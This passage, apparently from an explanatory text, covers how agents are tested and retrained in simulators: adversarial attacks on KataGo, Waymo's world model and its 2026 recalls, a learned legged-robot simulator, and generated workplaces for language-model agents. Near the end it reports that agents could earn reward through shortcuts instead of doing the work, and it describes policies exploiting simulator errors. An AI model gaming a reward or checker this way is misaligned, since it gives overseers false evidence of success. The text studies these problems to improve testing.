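Developers might accept an agent that still fails if each round of retraining made the next failure harder to find. The Go experiments offer some evidence that it does. The separate adversary won only 4% of games when the nine-round program examined 4,096 positions per move, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo with the same amount of search. The new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much training to keep winning when the defended program's search increased from 256 to 1,024 positions per move.

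*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* measures robustness as the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Researchers can only find upper limits on this amount. A successful attack shows that the amount is no higher than what the attacker used, but a failed attack may just mean that the attacker's training went badly. Three of the intermediate programs seemed robust because their own adversaries did poorly against them, yet the final adversary beat all three.

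An attacker can also build on earlier attacks. The additional training for the ring attacks on the May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo took about 1,160, 1,100 and 290 days on a single graphics processor. The last figure is less than 1% of the computation that went into KataGo. A better training schedule may explain part of the drop, but another year of defensive training hadn't increased the computation needed for the next attack by someone who already had the previous one. Once an attack is public, others may not need to train anything, since a human expert reproduced several of these attacks by hand.

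The argument for retraining is stronger when nobody is trying to make the agent fail. If retraining reduces a warehouse robot's failure rate from one in 1,000 episodes to one in 10,000, counting any new failures it introduces, the robot will have a tenth as many accidents, even if a determined tester could still find a failure in an afternoon.

More rounds might also work better if finding failures took less computation. The Go researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. A faster way to find new attacks would let defenders train against many more of them, though attackers could use it too.

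## Does a simulator that can generate almost anything remove the gap?

Retraining can only repair failures in situations that the simulator can produce. Programmers who write a simulator by hand have to add features such as icy roads and jaywalkers one at a time, and anything they leave out has a probability of zero. Newer simulators leave out far less. Some are world models, which learn from recordings. In others, a language model generates a whole workplace as the agent acts.

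### An elephant on the road

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as its cars' sensors would record them. These sensors include cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. The Waymo model can therefore produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

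Engineers can steer the model in three ways:

- They can change what the car does. Starting from a recorded drive, for example, they can test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- They can change the layout of the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words.

Steering a simulator by text makes its input space enormous. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words, more than the number of pictures in the mouse's maze. Most of these sequences are nonsense and many others describe nearly the same scene, but engineers can try only a tiny fraction of the rest. Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles, but as Sifakis objected, mileage alone doesn't show which situations the software met.

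Waymo describes the model as a way to prepare its driving software for rare events and as a tougher safety benchmark. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning in the announcement or say how much the software learns from the generated scenes rather than just being tested in them. The Chinese company Baidu was more specific about Apollo World, a similar model it presented in November 2026. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that Baidu already uses the model to test its robotaxis on complete trips, and that its chief architect called the model "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety".

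### Floods and closed lanes

Three of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned cars that drove onto flooded or closed roads. Waymo owns the cars, so it can carry out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

On 20 April, two months after the announcement, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety agency in May, the car detected water it might not be able to drive through, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 cars. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

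The June recall covered 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June, it had updated the software on all its driverless cars.

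In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they were still entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Waymo had released an update on 6 November to reduce how often the cars encountered closed freeway lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days before the recall (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a fix.

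These failures are compatible with a good average record. Rivers also cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The eleven incidents don't prove that the June update failed, because they don't include the closed lanes that the cars passed without entering.

The flood shows that being able to generate a situation doesn't guarantee that the software can handle it. The recall reports on the flood and the construction zones don't mention simulation, so they don't explain why the car failed. Waymo may never have simulated a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, or may have simulated one in which the water behaved unrealistically. The software may also have handled the simulated flood and failed only in the real one. Rebuilding the scene and running the software again, as in the earlier example of the stalled drawers, would help distinguish these explanations.

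More realistic pictures of floods would not necessarily have prevented the accident, because the car had already detected the water. The software needed to treat slowing down as the wrong response. A simulator can teach or test that only if someone has worked out how deep the simulated water is and what it would do to the car.

### A walking simulator without falls

A world model can also be wrong about the situations it generates. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (November 2026) examined a published world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, a fiftieth of a second later, from its last 32 states and joint commands. Each state is a list of 45 numbers, such as the body's speed and the angle of each joint. During policy training, the network runs on its own predictions for 100 steps, or two seconds.

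The model's developers had released a trained network and ten recordings of a simulated robot walking, 200 seconds in all. Singh rebuilt the network, trained new versions of it on these recordings, and trained walking policies inside those versions. Singh tested the policies in a separate physics simulator with hand-written equations of motion, but nobody tested them on a real robot.

The recordings contained no falls. In the rebuilt world models, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. In the physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

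The policies' returns in imagination did not reveal how often they would fall in the physics episodes. Policies from three rebuilt models earned average imagined returns of 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the developers' released network earned only 2.07 in imagination, but it fell in 10% of the physics episodes. The developers report training their network on 6 million steps, while the rebuilt models had fewer than 8,000.

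Singh found several likely reasons for the falls. The part of the network that predicts the end of an episode was trained without any examples of falls, so it couldn't learn what leads to one. Even when given the true states just before a fall, it predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of the developers' own walking policy. Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates that the policies practised were close to any in the recordings.

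### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 ways of walking, and a world model correctly predicts the return of 999 of them. The best of these has a return of 0.8. The remaining one makes the robot fall and has a return of 0, but the model predicts 0.9. Training will select this one because it has the highest predicted return, even though the model is right in 99.9% of cases.

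Real training reaches the same result gradually. Each update makes actions with a high predicted return more likely. If the model overestimates the return in some unfamiliar posture, the policy moves towards that posture, and more of its experience then comes from there. The imagined episodes can't correct the error, because the same model generates their outcomes. Xu and colleagues' DreamTest avoids most of this problem by using imagined episodes only to choose which tests to run in the real simulator.

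Making the world model more accurate on average may not help. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics simulator, including a lot of noisy and random movement, and trained new world models on them. Singh then ran the developers' policy inside each model. This policy had fallen only once in 80 episodes in the physics simulator, so it should rarely fall in a good model of that simulator. The table compares the released network with the most accurate of the new ones.

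| World model | Error 1 step ahead | Error 8 steps ahead | Error 100 steps ahead | Error 368 steps ahead | Imagined episodes in which the developers' policy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released network | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New network, 6 million steps | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The new network predicted better for the first two seconds, but a reliable policy couldn't walk in it. Singh trained policies in two of the other new networks, and neither network produced a policy that walked. In one, the policy learned to end each imagined episode almost at once, because it was penalized whenever several parts of the network made different predictions about what came next, and this penalty outweighed the reward for walking.

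This experiment is weak evidence against using more data, because Singh traces part of the failure to design mistakes, including too little training. In a more informative experiment, Singh started from the released network and trained 18 slightly altered copies on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted that simulator better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed, and Singh doesn't know why.

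Running the developers' policy inside each copy predicted much better which copies would produce walking policies. But this check may measure only how far a copy has moved from the original network. It also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

### Training the simulator against its own exploiters

Developers can instead look for the errors that a policy might exploit and correct those. In May 2026, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, described this as a game between a world model M̂ and a policy π:

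min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π; M) − V(π; M̂)|

Here M is the real environment, and V is the policy's return in either M or the model. The policy maximizes the model's prediction error, and the model minimizes the largest error that a policy can produce. This resembles the game between teacher and student in adaptive training, but the goal here is to improve the simulator.

Searching through all policies directly would take too much computation. Dann and colleagues proved that it is enough to train a policy whose reward is the model's own error. If V_err is the largest discounted sum of one-step errors that any policy can collect, then

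largest gap in return ≤ γ × L × V_err

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how sharply the predicted return can change between similar states. If even a policy that hunts for errors finds few of them, no policy's predicted return can be far wrong.

The practical method repeats four steps:

1. A data-collecting policy acts in the real environment.
2. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real next states from the model's predictions.
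3. The model learns to make predictions that the critic can't distinguish from real ones.
4. The data-collecting policy learns to reach places where the critic still finds large errors.

In a simple test, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap where a strong wind pushed it downwards. Random data rarely included the gap, so the model got the wind wrong there. The critic detected this, and most of the data in the next rounds came from around the gap.

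The researchers also compared the method with ordinary training on five control tasks, in which the initial data under-represented difficult situations such as contact with the ground. The method reduced the prediction error in those situations by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On a pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. This trade-off can be worthwhile if the difficult situations are the ones that policies exploit.

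They then trained new policies entirely inside the learned models. On four tasks, these policies came close to the best possible return in the real environment. Policies trained inside a model learned in the usual way, from a reward-seeking policy's data, achieved little on three of the four.

The "real environment" in these four tasks was a physics simulator, where mistakes did no damage and each method could take a million steps. On a physical robot, a policy that seeks out the model's errors would probably make the robot fall over much of the time. The method also needs data from everywhere a later policy might go, so the coverage problem now arises in training the simulator instead of the agent.

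### Workplaces made of text

Simulators for language-model agents are even more open-ended. Such an agent combines a language model with a harness, a program that carries out the model's actions and returns the results. The agent's environment might be a set of files, a company's mailbox or a customer who wants a refund, and another language model can play the customer. A checker, either a program or a language model, determines whether the agent succeeded. Developers can report the checker's outputs as a test score or use them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

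Several systems generate such environments automatically for training. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentGen, which creates environments and planning tasks, and SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, which turn existing software projects into programming tasks. EnvScaler (2026) writes whole environments as programs. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) says it does this partly to avoid the inconsistencies that arise when a language model improvises the world. The language model that wrote Craftax levels for a game-playing agent worked similarly.

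The choice of environment can change which agent looks safest. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 safety benchmarks and found that most use constrained, sandboxed environments. They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, but a developer can't assume that results from one simulated workplace will hold in the others.

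### Two lamps in Cairo

*Memphis*, published in November 2026, is unusual because its simulated workplace copies a real one. Ahmed and Khalil first had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol direct two workers in Cairo by chat message for five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built as possible, and the workers built two. The researchers then simulated the first two shifts, with one language model playing the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

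They first wrote the simulator as ordinary code, but every round of checks revealed a new case that the rules didn't cover. The language model could handle almost anything, but not consistently. In one early trial, it generated an outcome in which the workers couldn't find the delivery address and 14 finished lamps never arrived, while in another they found the address easily. The model also made the world too easy, for example by letting an untested lamp design work every time.

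The researchers therefore wrote a file of facts that the model has to follow. It contains the prices and stock that the real workers saw, and for things they didn't see, values drawn at random from plausible ranges, as in domain randomisation. Setbacks such as late taxis occur as often as they did in the real chats.

Ahmed and Khalil also derived a limit on how far errors in the simulator can change an agent's average score:

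|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ E[ε(h_t, a_t)], summed over the steps t

J is the average number of lamps that the agent π delivers, and R_max is the most lamps the budget can buy. The history h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, and a_t is the agent's next action. The error ε is the largest difference between any event's probability in the real world and in the simulator at that step. If R_max were 20 and the average error were 0.001 over 200 steps, the score could be wrong by up to 20 × 200 × 0.001 = 4 lamps. The researchers didn't estimate the errors, so the formula gives no numerical guarantee for Memphis.

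The average E in the formula covers the situations this particular agent would reach in the real world. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for one agent and badly wrong for another that makes different choices. The researchers checked the simulator's logs from the ten final trials with Sol to see how much of the simulated city was based on observation. Among the entries that named a business, 67.3% named only businesses that the real workers or their manager had dealt with. In trials where the agent received a page of advice on parts and suppliers, the share was 75.1%.

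Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that both percentages overstate the coverage. The percentages are based on mentions rather than decisions, and even the familiar businesses had 59 details drawn from ranges. When a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, managed the simulated workers, it dealt with unfamiliar businesses more often, so its score probably depended more on invented facts.

Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without the advice and 9.2 with it. It often repeated mistakes it had made in the real world, such as buying too few stands. This resemblance is partly built in, because the simulated shops are short of the same parts as the real ones. The researchers have no evidence yet that scores in Memphis predict how an agent would do with real workers.

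Ahmed and Khalil suggest that the same approach could produce training environments. But training would lead the agent into situations that the real attempt never reached, so the approach would require new real attempts as the agent changed. The ANYmal policies had the same problem when they strayed far from the recorded walking.

### Changing everything except the suspected cause

Generated environments can also help explain a failure. Suppose an agent adds up figures in a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. The spreadsheet may have confused it, or it may tend to stop before delivering its work. ProbeAgent, also published in November 2026, tests such explanations with sibling environments, which are new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the subject, the data or the file format. A sibling might ask the agent to query a database and save the result in a different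 kind of file. If the agent again forgets to save, the spreadsheet probably didn't cause the failure.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 proposed explanations this way:

| Result in the sibling environments | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of them | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

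Only 20 of the explanations clearly described a general habit of the agent. A developer who retrained on every failure as if it revealed such a habit would often be correcting an error that happened in only one task. Some of the 48 errors that never recurred may still be real habits, because an error that recurs in one sibling out of five would be absent from three siblings about half the time.

Creating the tasks was easier than making sure they were sound. An automatic check first ran each new task with a known solution, which had to pass, and with an agent that did nothing, which had to fail. In 1,451 rounds of building, this check rejected 349 candidates. A language model then reviewed the remaining candidates and rejected 638 more, over half of them.

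The reviewer's most common objection, in 565 rounds, was that an agent could earn the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the work. The automatic check can't detect this because neither the known solution nor the idle agent tries the shortcut. In 323 rounds, the checker didn't test what the instructions asked for. The reviewer can make mistakes too, but an agent trained on thousands of unreviewed tasks would probably learn many shortcuts, as the driving agents in Tartu learned to drive around the stop line.

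### What stays expensive

Anyone can now ask for a flooded street or an angry customer in a sentence, but a tester also needs to know how likely that situation is to estimate a failure rate. In Memphis, real technicians missed their promised time in three of the five recorded cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 85%. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that narrowing this to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 real projects like the one in Cairo.

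Checks can also miss errors in the facts given to the simulator. The simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of their promises, because the facts file listed almost none of them as ever late. Claude Opus 5.5 audited every trial and didn't flag this, since each technician behaved as the file specified. The researchers found the error only when they compared the simulated delays with the real ones. If realistic delays had lasted about two hours on the day of collection, the agents with the page of advice would have delivered 1.2 to 2.3 fewer lamps per trial.

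Such checks become more important as agents improve. Suppose 5% of generated tasks are broken so that no agent can pass them, and the agent also fails 5% of the sound ones. Broken tasks then account for about half of its failures. If the agent improves until it fails only 1% of the sound tasks, broken tasks account for 84%. A search for failures, or a teacher that favours tasks the agent fails, will then mostly select broken tasks.
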